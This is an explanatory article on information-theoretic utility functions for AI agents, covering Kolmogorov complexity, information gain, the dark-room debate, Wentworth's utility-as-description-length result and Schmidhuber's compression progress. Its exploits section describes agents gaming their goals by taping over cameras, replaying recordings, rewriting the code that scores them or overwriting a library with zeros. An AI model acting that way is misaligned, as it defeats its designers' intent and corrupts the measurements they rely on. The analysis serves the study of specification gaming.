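# Utility functions built from compression and information gain, and how agents can exploit them

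## Measuring information and giving an agent a goal

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to score highly on some measure, called its utility function. In most designs, the score comes from outside, as a number called the reward that the agent receives after each action. Some researchers have instead defined the utility function using the mathematics of information. Their agents score points for making data simpler, finding shorter encodings of what they have already observed, or learning as much as possible about the world.

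One reason to want such a goal is that rewards take work to supply. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal. Somebody has to supervise the robot or write the module. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed an internal "curiosity reward" for agents whose outside reward is rare or absent. His premise was that a better explanation of the past usually helps with whatever task comes next. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, claims that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed a class of possible worlds and a starting probability for each. The designer can also state the goal in one line, as "learn as much as possible", instead of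 writing a long and disputed list of human values.

Even a one-line formula can have a maximum that its author never thought of. Finding that maximum requires knowing exactly what the formula measures.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable translation. An ordinary laptop qualifies if one ignores the limits of its memory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of measuring the information in a string of bits by the shortest program that produces it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

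K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed universal computer, p runs over its programs, and U(p) = x means that p outputs x and then halts. The usual definition adds a technical condition, that no valid program is the beginning of another valid program, so that the machine can tell where each one ends.

The choice of U changes K(x) by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show why with two programming languages. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of any Java program gives a LISP program with the same output. So for any string, K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of that compiler, and the same argument works in the other direction. This is why people commonly leave out the machine's name and speak of *the* Kolmogorov complexity, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026)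 remark. The constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it can dominate K(x) for a string of a few hundred bits.

A harder limitation is that no program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. A slightly longer program could then use it to compute the complexity of every string in order of length, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds one million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the program that printed it is far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity is also below a million. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

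One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The length of that program falls towards K(x), but some shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever halt. A file compressor gives a cruder upper bound. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states that, for any computable lossless compressor, K(x) is at most the length of the compressed file plus a constant.

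The bound can be very loose. In *Estimating the Algorithmic Complexity of Stock Markets*, a 2015 paper on financial data, the compressor gzip made a series built from the digits of pi about half a percent larger, although a short program can print those digits. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* criticises scientists who treat compressed file sizes as estimates of K. The gap also matters for agents, because a working agent with a goal stated in terms of K needs a computable stand-in and will maximise that instead.

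### Priors, entropy and information gain

An agent that does not know which world it is in needs a prior, meaning a probability for each possibility before it has observed anything. The Solomonoff prior gets these probabilities from program lengths. For a string x,

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x

Each additional bit in an explanation halves its weight (Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi, 2019, *A theory of incremental compression*), so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi's estimate for regular strings gives one million zeros a probability of at least roughly one in 400 million, up to a constant factor, while a typical string of a million coin flips gets about 2^−1,000,000.

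The predicted probability of a symbol coming next is the weight of the history with that symbol appended, divided by the weight of the history alone. The same method covers worlds as well as strings if the programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations.

The prior is called "universal" because, for any computable probability distribution f, it gives each string at least 2^−K(f) times the probability that f gives it, again up to a constant factor. But the choice of computer matters more here, because a difference of c bits in the length of a program changes its weight by a factor of 2^c. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically.

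Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures the uncertainty in a random source:

H(P) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)), summed over the outcomes x

The surprise of a single outcome x is log₂(1/p(x)), and entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Unlike K, which measures an individual string, entropy measures the source that produces the strings. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is a very long string of the highest complexity. The two measures agree on average when the source is simple, because the expected value of K lies between the entropy H(P) and H(P) + K(P), plus a constant.

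Information gain concerns the agent's beliefs, its probabilities for the various worlds. It measures how far an observation moves them:

IG = Σ new(w) · log₂(new(w)/old(w)), summed over the possible worlds w

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the new beliefs from the old. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) gives this measure for agents that seek knowledge. If two worlds are equally probable and an observation settles which one is real, the gain is 1 bit. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, each flip carries 1 bit of surprise but no information gain, because the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the world.

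*AIXIjs* uses a slightly different formula for the gain from a single observation: the entropy of the old beliefs minus the entropy of the new ones. The two formulas have the same expected value but can disagree on a particular observation. If the agent gives one world a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the evidence moves both to 50%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits but the difference in entropy is about −0.53 bits, as though the agent had lost information by learning that it was overconfident. Divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative.

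### Three strings of one billion bits

Three strings, each one billion bits (125 million bytes) long, show how much a string's complexity can differ from its size.

The first consists entirely of zeros. A program that prints it needs an instruction to print zeros and the number of zeros to print. Stating a number n in a form that marks its own end takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits by Grünwald and Vitányi's bound, or about 40 bits for a billion. So K is at most about 40 bits plus a constant for the instruction. It may be lower, because "one billion" has a short description.

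The second string is produced by fair coin flips. At most a fraction 2^−100 of all strings of this length have a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself, so the chance of flipping one is less than one in 10^30. K is therefore almost certainly about one billion bits, and the shortest program does little more than contain the string and print it.

The third string comes from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a short secret seed into a long string that looks random to anyone with limited computing time. The generator in Jax, a numerical computing library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A program that outputs the whole string needs the seed, the generator's code and the string's length. Suppose the seed is 256 bits. Even if the code took 10,000 bits, K would be at most about 10,300 bits, or one part in 100,000 of the string's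 length.

The widely used library zlib is an example of an ordinary compressor. Its *Technical Details* reports a test in which a 50-megabyte file of zeros shrank to about 49 kilobytes, close to the format's theoretical limit of 1,032 to 1. When data will not shrink, zlib stores them as they are and adds five bytes for every 16 kilobytes, an overhead of about 0.03%. The sizes in the last column follow from this limit and this overhead.

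| String of one billion bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Size after zlib |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | At most about 40 bits, plus a constant | About 970,000 bits |
| Fair coin flips | About 1,000,000,000 bits | About 1,000,300,000 bits |
| Generator output, 256-bit seed | At most about 300 bits, plus the generator's code | About 1,000,300,000 bits |

The compressor gives the same result for the second and third strings, although their complexities differ by a factor of around 100,000. A better compressor would not help if it had to run in reasonable time. Under the definition set out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), no test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the seed's length) can tell a pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A compressor can serve as such a test by answering "pseudorandom"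 whenever the file shrinks by a hundred bits. Real coin flips almost never shrink that much, so if the generator's output often did, the compressor would tell the two apart, which the definition rules out.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the average code length. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy of n bits of generator output is greater than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage. The Shannon entropy of the same output is only the length of the seed, here 256 bits. The theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so applying it to one cipher with a 256-bit seed is an extrapolation. It also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

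K is small for the third string because its definition doesn't include the time needed to find the program. Trying all 2^256 seeds would eventually find the right one. The program itself runs quickly, so a version of K that limits only running time is still the length of the seed plus a constant. Someone who has the seed can compress the string immediately, but without it the string is practically indistinguishable from coin flips.

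### Agents, utilities and exploits

The standard formal model, which Leike lays out, runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the record of all actions and observations so far is its history. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. A world, or environment, is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together a policy π and a world ν fix the probability of every history h. If w(ν) is the agent's prior for each world and u is its utility function, the expected utility of the policy is

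V(π) = Σ w(ν) · P(h | π, ν) · u(h), summed over all worlds ν and all histories h up to some final step

An expected-utility agent follows the policy with the highest V. If its utility is information gain, it chooses a one-in-four chance of 10 bits over a certain 2 bits, because the expected gain is 2.5 bits. In the familiar case from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, u is the sum of the rewards, but a designer can use any other function.

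A utility function of the history, such as the number of bits zlib saves when compressing the agent's record, depends only on that record. A utility function of beliefs, such as information gain, scores the agent's internal state. If the agent has a fixed prior and reasons perfectly, Bayes' rule determines its beliefs from the history, so a utility function of beliefs is also a function of the history. This does not hold for an agent with limited computing power. For example, Schmidhuber's compression progress is the number of bits saved on the same history when an improved compressor replaces the old one, so it also depends on what the compressor has learned by then.

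A utility function can also apply to the world rather than to the agent's observations. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines utility on the sequence of states the world passes through, and treats utility as external to the agent. For example, a designer could score the simplicity of everything in a warehouse, including the corners that no camera covers. The agent then has to estimate its score from what it can observe.

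An exploit is a policy that scores highly by the formula without doing what the designer meant the formula to reward. Because the formula doesn't include the designer's intention, an exploit may be the optimal policy.

In some exploits, the agent builds real objects that score well. If it earns utility for large amounts of data with short descriptions, it can fill disks with zeros. The measurement is then accurate, because the disks do hold billions of bits with a complexity of a few dozen bits plus a constant. If it earns utility for complex data, as measured by zlib, it can use a pseudorandom generator to expand 256 random bits into a billion bits, which score as well as a billion coin flips.

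In other exploits, the agent corrupts the measurement by putting tape over its camera, playing itself a recording, or rewriting the part of its software that counts the bits. Its score goes up but no longer corresponds to anything in the outside world.

The boundary between these depends on what the utility function applies to. Schmidhuber describes an agent that always stays in the dark, so its visual input is extremely compressible. It could have recorded the same unchanging blackness in a bright room by taping over its camera. A utility function that scores only the visual record cannot distinguish the two cases, but one that applies to the world can, at least if the agent's model of the world includes the tape.

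The model also limits which exploits the theory can describe. In Leike's set-up, as in most of this literature, the agent is separate from the environment and influences it only through its actions. Such an agent can tape over a camera in the environment but cannot rewrite its own compressor, because the compressor is part of the agent. Leike points out that real agents run on hardware inside their environment, and that the theory of decisions for such agents is underdeveloped. A proof in the standard model that a utility function is safe from exploits therefore does not apply to an agent that can edit its own code.

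## Rewarding simple data or complex data

The most direct way to turn Kolmogorov complexity into a goal is to score the agent's data by their simplicity or complexity. The best policy is then easy to work out, because the simplest strings of any length are monotonous and the most complex ones look like the results of random coin flips.

### Low complexity, bits saved and the compression ratio

Suppose an agent runs for a fixed number of steps and its utility is −K(history), so it scores best when a short program can reproduce everything it has done and seen. The best policy is to find constant input and keep repeating one action. If the agent's camera delivers a million bits per second, a day in front of a blank wall produces 86.4 billion bits of history, which a program of about 47 bits plus a constant can print. On a busy street, every passing car would add bits to the program needed. If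 the agent can choose the length of its history, it does slightly better by switching itself off at the first step, which saves the bits that state the length.

The strength of this preference depends on how the designer measures complexity. If the wall displayed the output of a pseudorandom generator, the day's history would gain perhaps 10,000 bits of true Kolmogorov complexity, but nearly 86.4 billion bits as measured by zlib.

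A designer who wants the agent to find regularities in a large amount of data might reward the number of bits saved instead:

S(x) = length(x) − K(x)

If the length of the history is fixed, this is the same goal as before, because subtracting K from a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The goals come apart when the agent can affect the length, for example by running for longer, adding cameras or, if the utility applies to the world, filling more disks. For N zeros, the bound on K from the previous section gives

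S ≥ N − log₂ N − 2 log₂ log₂ N − c

where c is the length of the instruction to print zeros. This has no upper limit. Doubling N adds about N bits to the length and only one or two bits to the program. Nothing else that fits in the same space can do noticeably better, since no string of N bits can save more than N bits. The optimal policy is therefore to build the largest repetitive object that the agent's resources allow. If the disks already hold a library, the agent gains by overwriting it with zeros.

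The amount of data affects the reward here far more than its simplicity does. Two billion bits of generator output save almost twice as many bits as one billion zeros, although the shortest program for the generator output is much longer. If the reward used zlib instead of K, the agent would need zeros or other data that zlib can compress.

Dividing by the length seems like a natural fix, because the score 1 − K(x)/length(x) cannot exceed 1. The table compares the two scores without the constant c, using an assumed complexity of 200 million bits for a billion bits of library text.

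| Object | Length in bits | Complexity in bits | Bits saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library text | 1 billion | 200 million | 800 million | 80% |
| Coin flips | 1 billion | About 1 billion | About 0 | About 0% |
| Zeros | 1 billion | At most 40 | Almost 1 billion | 99.999996% |
| Zeros | 1 trillion | At most 51 | Almost 1 trillion | 99.999999995% |

A string of zeros still scores highest, but the division weakens the incentive to build more storage. Going from a billion zeros to a trillion adds less than 0.000004 percentage points to the score, so even a small penalty for using materials would stop the agent from building, though it would still fill its disk with zeros.

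An agent rewarded for high complexity will instead record static, because fair coin flips almost always come close to the highest complexity possible for their length. Agents that seek surprise are similarly drawn to noise. An agent rewarded for complexity needs a physical source of randomness because it can't produce this complexity by computation. Running a program on a string adds at most the program's length, plus a constant, to the string's complexity. The agent also can't confirm its score, because searching for shorter programs can only lower its estimate of K.

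Rewarding intermediate complexity doesn't help either. Suppose the designer gives the highest score to data whose complexity is 20% of their length, because library text has that property. Then 200 million coin flips followed by 800 million zeros score as well as a billion bits of library text. Padding random bits with zeros can match almost any pair of length and complexity, so a utility function needs some other measure of structure to distinguish meaningful data from padded noise.

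### The dark-room problem

Brain researchers have argued about the blank-wall problem for years. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise has the same meaning here as in information theory, and free energy is an upper bound on it. The obvious objection is that an animal with this goal should find a dark room and stay there.

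Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), where Friston gave the standard reply. Darkness has low entropy as a signal, but surprise also depends on the agent's model. An agent whose model predicts a varied environment will find the dark room surprising and leave.

Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,000 at each step and divides the rest equally among 16 lit scenes. Darkness then produces about 10 bits of surprise per step, even though the signal never changes. A lit scene produces about 4 bits, so the agent minimises its surprise by going outside. If the model gave darkness a probability of 99%, darkness would produce about 0.014 bits per step and the agent would stay. Friston accepts this consequence and points to animals that live in caves.

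*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. It counts an inborn aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar among the beliefs that define surprise, though most people would call an aversion a desire. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* is more explicit about this. It says the agent leaves the dark room because of its "prior preferences", since a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, though a bat might.

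This suggests that the reply may depend on a goal hidden in the agent's expectations. Thornton, the information theorist, argued that if theorists may give the agent any model they like, the claim that it minimises surprise is true by definition, but if they may not, the agent ends up in the dark room.

He illustrated the first half with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. The first predicts pixels from the way light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second relies on the statistics of the image, finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

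Clark, the philosopher, answered that natural selection would narrow the choice of model, because robots with unsuitable models would fail to survive and reproduce. Friston added that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. But Clark also pointed out that one first has to choose the environment and the period over which to average.

The dispute resumed in 2020, when Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* compared the standard reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's explanation of apparently unrewarded behaviour, which was that people reward themselves for it. In the same way, one can explain giving to charity by saying that people predict they will give, and no behaviour could count against such a theory. Appealing to hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone lying in a dark room can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die.

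In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied that agents make optimistic predictions, such as having adequate blood sugar during a famine, and act to make them come true. They see no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. They also say the theory is testable, because once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

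Sun and Firestone argue in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that appealing to optimistic predictions is "smuggling in desires after all", since which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast. People also try to falsify some of their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, although the theory seems to imply that the prediction should lead them to drink. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends the free-energy principle but also rejects this use of "optimism", because an agent that sought out dark rooms would be equally "optimistic" about sitting in them.

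Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer a different defence in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that minimising prediction error over the long term makes an agent curious, so it leaves the room. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the long term is. They also doubt that this defence explains why people replay a favourite song, from which they have little left to learn.

One way to test whether built-in expectations are what make a surprise-minimising agent leave a dark room is to remove them and let the agent learn its probabilities from what it observes. If it uses Laplace's rule, it estimates the chance of another dark observation after n dark ones in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its total surprise over the first n observations in the dark is then log₂(n + 1), or about 10 bits for 1,000 observations. Outside, with 16 equally likely and unpredictable scenes, even an agent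 with a perfect model would accumulate 4,000 bits over the same number of observations. An agent that only wants to minimise its surprise over those 1,000 observations should therefore stay in the room.

So the standard reply works only if the agent keeps some expectations despite the evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues more or less say this. Their agents have high inborn confidence in certain bodily predictions, and therefore act on the world instead of revising them. This may be right as biology, and evolution could explain where the confidence comes from. Evolution doesn't supply it in an artificial agent, so the designer must choose which expectations the agent won't give up, and those expectations contain the goal.

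### Expected utility as description length

The robot examples suggest that a suitable model could make almost any behaviour count as minimising surprise. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations who posts as johnswentworth, gave a general argument for this in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). He showed that maximising any expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of a description of the world under the right code.

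If Q is a probability distribution over outcomes, the most efficient code for Q describes an outcome x in log₂(1/Q(x)) bits, so more likely outcomes get shorter descriptions. (This length is rarely a whole number, but encoding many outcomes together makes the rounding negligible.) We call Q the coding model because it serves only to define the code and need not match what the agent believes.

Now take any utility function u and any positive number a, and let

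Q(x) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(a·u(x)), summed over all outcomes x

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

L(x) = log₂(1/Q(x)) = log₂ Z − a·u(x)

For any policy, the expected length is therefore log₂ Z minus a times the expected utility. Since Z and a are the same for every policy, the policy with the shortest expected description has the highest expected utility. Conversely, given any coding model Q, setting u(x) = log₂ Q(x) gives a utility function whose best policy is the one with the shortest expected description under Q.

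Suppose an agent decides what to store on a warehouse full of disks, and its designer values a library at 2, random data at 1 and zeros at 0. With a = 1, Z is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

| Contents of the disks | Utility | 2^u | Probability in Q | Description length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| Random data | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Zeros | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

Consider an agent that can either store random data for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of the library and a 40% chance of zeros. Storing random data has an expected utility of 1 and an expected description length of 1.81 bits. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.2 and an expected description length of 1.61 bits, so it is better by both criteria. Choosing a = 2 would double the differences in length without changing any decision.

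The zeros have the longest description in this code, although their Kolmogorov complexity is by far the lowest. Sonata Green, a commenter on Wentworth's post, had asked about a similar case in which someone wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, but each hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answered that the code should give smooth walls even longer descriptions.

Wentworth also splits the expected length into two parts, the entropy of the outcomes that the policy produces and the divergence of their distribution from Q. For the gamble these are 0.97 and 0.64 bits. He reads this as a drive to make the world more predictable and to make it resemble the coding model. However, an agent with full control makes the most valued outcome certain rather than copying Q. Storing the library every time takes 0.81 bits, whereas producing the three outcomes in Q's proportions would average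 1.38.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, had reached the same formula from a different starting point. They required rewards to be real numbers, to add up over successive events and to be higher for more probable events, and proved that only a positive constant times the logarithm of probability satisfies all three. They too convert desirabilities into probabilities by exponentiating them. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) calls the constant a conversion factor between utility and information.

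Another commenter on Wentworth's post, mattmacdermott, points out that Friston's expected free energy combines a term for information gain with a term identical to Wentworth's expected description length. The commenter adds that Friston often obtains the "preferred" probabilities by writing down a utility function and exponentiating it. In those models, at least, the expectations that keep the agent out of the dark room are a utility function rewritten as probabilities.

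The number of bits saved in this way may not reflect how much an outcome matters or how hard it is to achieve. The commenter localdeity imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which someone dislikes a random quarter. Avoiding all of those states shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however terrible they are. Wentworth considers this a strength, because the small saving correctly reflects how easy the preference is to satisfy. But localdeity replied that typing 100 chosen digits is much easier than becoming a trillionaire, yet narrows the possibilities far more. Wentworth answered examples of this kind by saying that one should also count what the energy or money could have achieved elsewhere. The bit count then depends on a model of much more than the task at hand.

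Unbounded utilities are a more technical difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo noted that there may be no limit to the number of paperclips someone wants, whereas a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Green pointed out that if more paperclips must always mean a shorter description, and lengths are whole numbers, then at most 50 outcomes can be better than one with a 50-bit description.

Rohin Shah answered that a world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before the agent has improved it, so there are more bits to save. Wentworth made this precise by capping the number of paperclips and then raising the cap. If utility equals the number of paperclips, a = 1, and the cap is 999,999, then a world with no paperclips takes about 1,000,000 bits to describe and a world with 999,999 takes about 1 bit. Raising the cap lengthens every description, but adding ten paperclips always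 shortens the description by exactly ten bits. In the limit every description is infinitely long, and one can keep only the differences in length.

That preserves comparisons between outcomes, but the result is no longer a usable code or Q a probability distribution, because Q's weights add up to infinity. An upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee a proper distribution either, although Ortega and Braun state their conversion for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit. As Wentworth notes, if every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the weights are all equal and their sum is infinite. The equivalence always holds when there are finitely many outcomes and every utility is finite.

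The utilities from the start of this section fit the same scheme. Setting u(x) = −K(x) and a = 1 makes Q(x) proportional to 2^−K(x), which is the Solomonoff prior up to a constant factor. An agent that compresses the world with this coding model looks for a blank wall. The bits-saved utility gives weights of 2^(length(x) − K(x)), whose sum is infinite, so it has no proper coding model unless something limits the size of the objects. An agent that uses the code from the warehouse example fills the disks with books. The blank-wall agent and the book agent both compress the world, so "compress the world" doesn't specify a goal until someone chooses the coding model.

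## Compression progress as a reward

The goals in the previous section score data under a fixed code. Schmidhuber's proposal instead rewards the agent for improving its code as it learns. An earlier statement of the idea, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), treats data as beautiful to an agent if the agent can compress them well, but adds that "known beauty is boring". Data are interesting only while the agent is getting better at compressing them.

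### The formula

The reward at step t + 1 is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the history of all observations, actions and rewards up to and including step t + 1. The compressor before the latest round of learning is p(t), and the compressor afterwards is p(t+1). C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to encode the history h with the compressor p. This number has to include the bits for the compressor's own rules as well as for the data that those rules fail to predict. Otherwise the agent could reduce C to zero by copying its whole history into the compressor.

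Suppose an agent has watched a light for 100 steps, recording 1 when it was on and 0 when it was off. (The example ignores actions and rewards.) The old compressor has found no pattern, so it uses one bit for each observation, or 100 bits. The learning algorithm then finds a rule that takes 30 bits to state and reproduces all 100 observations. The compressed length falls from 100 bits to 30, so the reward is 70. At the next step the light does what the rule predicts, the compressor doesn't change, and the reward is zero.

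The rule doesn't have to be exact. If it were right nine times in ten, correcting its errors would take about 0.47 bits per observation. The new total length would be about 77 bits and the reward about 23. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Newton's law of gravity, which doesn't explain the quantum fluctuations of an apple's atoms but still greatly shortens a record of falling apples.

### Why both compressors get the same history

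Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same data. Suppose a designer instead compared the number of bits the old compressor needs for the old history with the number the new compressor needs for the longer one. An agent with a history that compresses to 100 bits looks at a new scene, which adds 50 bits, and then learns something that saves 20. The total rises from 100 to 130, so the agent loses 30 bits of reward for looking. Under Schmidhuber's formula it gains 20, because the old compressor would have needed 150 bits for the longer history.

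When the mistaken version's rewards are added up over the agent's life, the intermediate compressed lengths cancel, leaving the first length minus the last. An agent maximises that total by making the compressed length of its final history as small as possible, so it goes back to the blank wall.

The correct version adds up to something else:

total progress = (sum of what each observation cost on arrival) − (cost of the whole history at the end)

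The cost on arrival is the number of bits that a new observation adds before the compressor has learned from it. The table gives this number for 1,000 one-bit observations.

| What the agent watches | Cost on arrival | Cost at the end | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness that it already expects | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The light, with the exact rule found at step 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

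Schmidhuber's examples of boring data are the first two cases, a dark room and a screen of white noise. He rejects Shannon's definition of surprise because white noise is highly surprising by that definition.

Under compression progress, a dark room still gives a little reward at first. The agent from the previous section that learns by Laplace's rule uses about 10 bits to encode its first 1,000 dark observations, so its total reward for them is at most about 10 bits. The bits-saved goal would give it almost 1,000 bits for the same observations and would keep rewarding it for as long as the darkness lasted. Compression progress therefore removes the incentive to fill disks with zeros.

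An agent earns the most total reward from data that look random at first and later turn out to have a short description. Such data include observations governed by an undiscovered law of nature, but also the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed the agent learns afterwards.

How much reward an agent gets from data also depends on what its compressor can learn. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of pi. An agent whose compressor only counts how often digits follow one another gets no more reward from them than from noise, but an agent whose compressor searches through programs could get a large reward.

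### Charging for time, and collecting the reward

In the basic version, C is the length of the program that reproduces the history, however slowly that program runs. Its lowest possible value is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the history. Schmidhuber also gives a version that charges for running time:

C(p, h) = length(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

where τ(p, h) is the number of steps that p takes to compute h. Halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. Suppose an agent has a 30-bit program that takes about 1,000 steps, and it discovers a 25-bit program that takes about a million. By length alone, the discovery earns 5 bits. With the charge for time, the cost rises from about 40 bits to about 45, so adopting the new program loses 5. The agent can also earn a few bits by speeding up a program it already has, without learning anything about the world.

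Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, it matters mainly when compression saves few bits. A billion steps add about 30 bits, which is negligible when compression saves a billion bits.

Calculating either version takes a lot of storage and computation. The agent has to keep its entire history, which Schmidhuber thinks is realistic. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second. In his scheme, the compressor runs separately from the part of the agent that chooses actions. It takes a copy of the history, measures its performance on that copy, tries to improve, and measures its performance on the same copy again. The agent receives the difference as a reward when this finishes, which may be long after the action that led to the discovery, so it must work out which action to credit.

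Schmidhuber leaves open how to measure progress accurately without repeatedly running compressors over all the data. A shortcut would change the agent's goal. For example, an agent that tested its compressors only on recent data could earn rewards for new patterns while forgetting old ones.

He arrived at compression progress by correcting an earlier reward. His 1990 system rewarded prediction errors, on the assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. The predictor doesn't improve when the errors come from noise, so the agent keeps returning to the noise. The 1991 version instead rewarded improvements in the predictor, and included a second network that learned to forecast those improvements. This network could learn that noise leads to no improvement. In a 1997 system, two competing modules proposed experiments and bet on the results, with the loser giving up reward to the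 winner, so each could gain reward only from knowledge that its opponent lacked.

### What Schmidhuber claimed for the drive

Schmidhuber claims that the drive for compression progress explains essential aspects of curiosity, science, art, music and jokes. The claim is easiest to apply to science. Newton's law of gravity allowed a shorter description of observations of falling objects, and general relativity shortened it further by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. In his view, a discovery is an unusually large improvement in compression, and curiosity is the tendency to choose experiments that are likely to produce such improvements. He sees this tendency in babies choosing toys as well as in physicists.

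Art and jokes work by combining familiar things. If the combination reveals a regularity that the audience had missed, describing the whole takes fewer bits than describing the parts separately. A scientist can write the regularity down, whereas someone enjoying a painting may not know which memories have just become more compressible. A listener should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and a strange new one in which they can find no pattern. Schmidhuber suggests that this is why twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why people who have studied twelve-tone music like it more. He also mentions seeing himself grin in the mirror while learning to juggle three balls, and his daughter grinning similarly when she learned to stand.

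This evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledges. He proposes experiments in which people predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment, to test whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. The experiments would be useful because the musical examples fit any theory on which people like moderate novelty. Nobody knows what compressor a listener has, either, so a theorist can explain almost any taste by assuming a suitable compressor. The dark-room debate had the same problem with the choice of model.

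Even if science yields compression progress, an artificial agent that maximises compression progress will do science only if nothing else yields more. Schmidhuber doesn't compare science with the alternatives in his examples.

In his 2009 paper he treats the drive as only part of a machine's goal. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he combines the reward for doing so with the curiosity reward, for instance by adding them. A universal learning algorithm could learn by itself that curiosity is useful, but he argues that building it in would save a potentially huge amount of computing time. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

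Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009. Later retellings say he recommended compression progress there as the best and most moral goal for an AI, but the blogger who covered the talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) mentioned no moral claim. According to the blogger, Schmidhuber described a human being as a computer that stores and compresses a lifetime of input, and said the important quantity is the change in the number of bits as the compression improves. He called a robot's stay in a dark room boring, and said that science and art are both about distilling the essence of things. The contemporary evidence therefore supports the view that he made a broad claim about human intelligence and proposed building the same drive into machines, but not that he made the moral claim.

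The blogger was unconvinced and asked where the compression was in Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*. Even if fractals explain the painting's appeal, people admire the painting, not the equations. Schmidhuber could reply that viewers are rewarded for finding a regularity in the painting, which requires looking at it, but that would not explain why some of them return to it for years.

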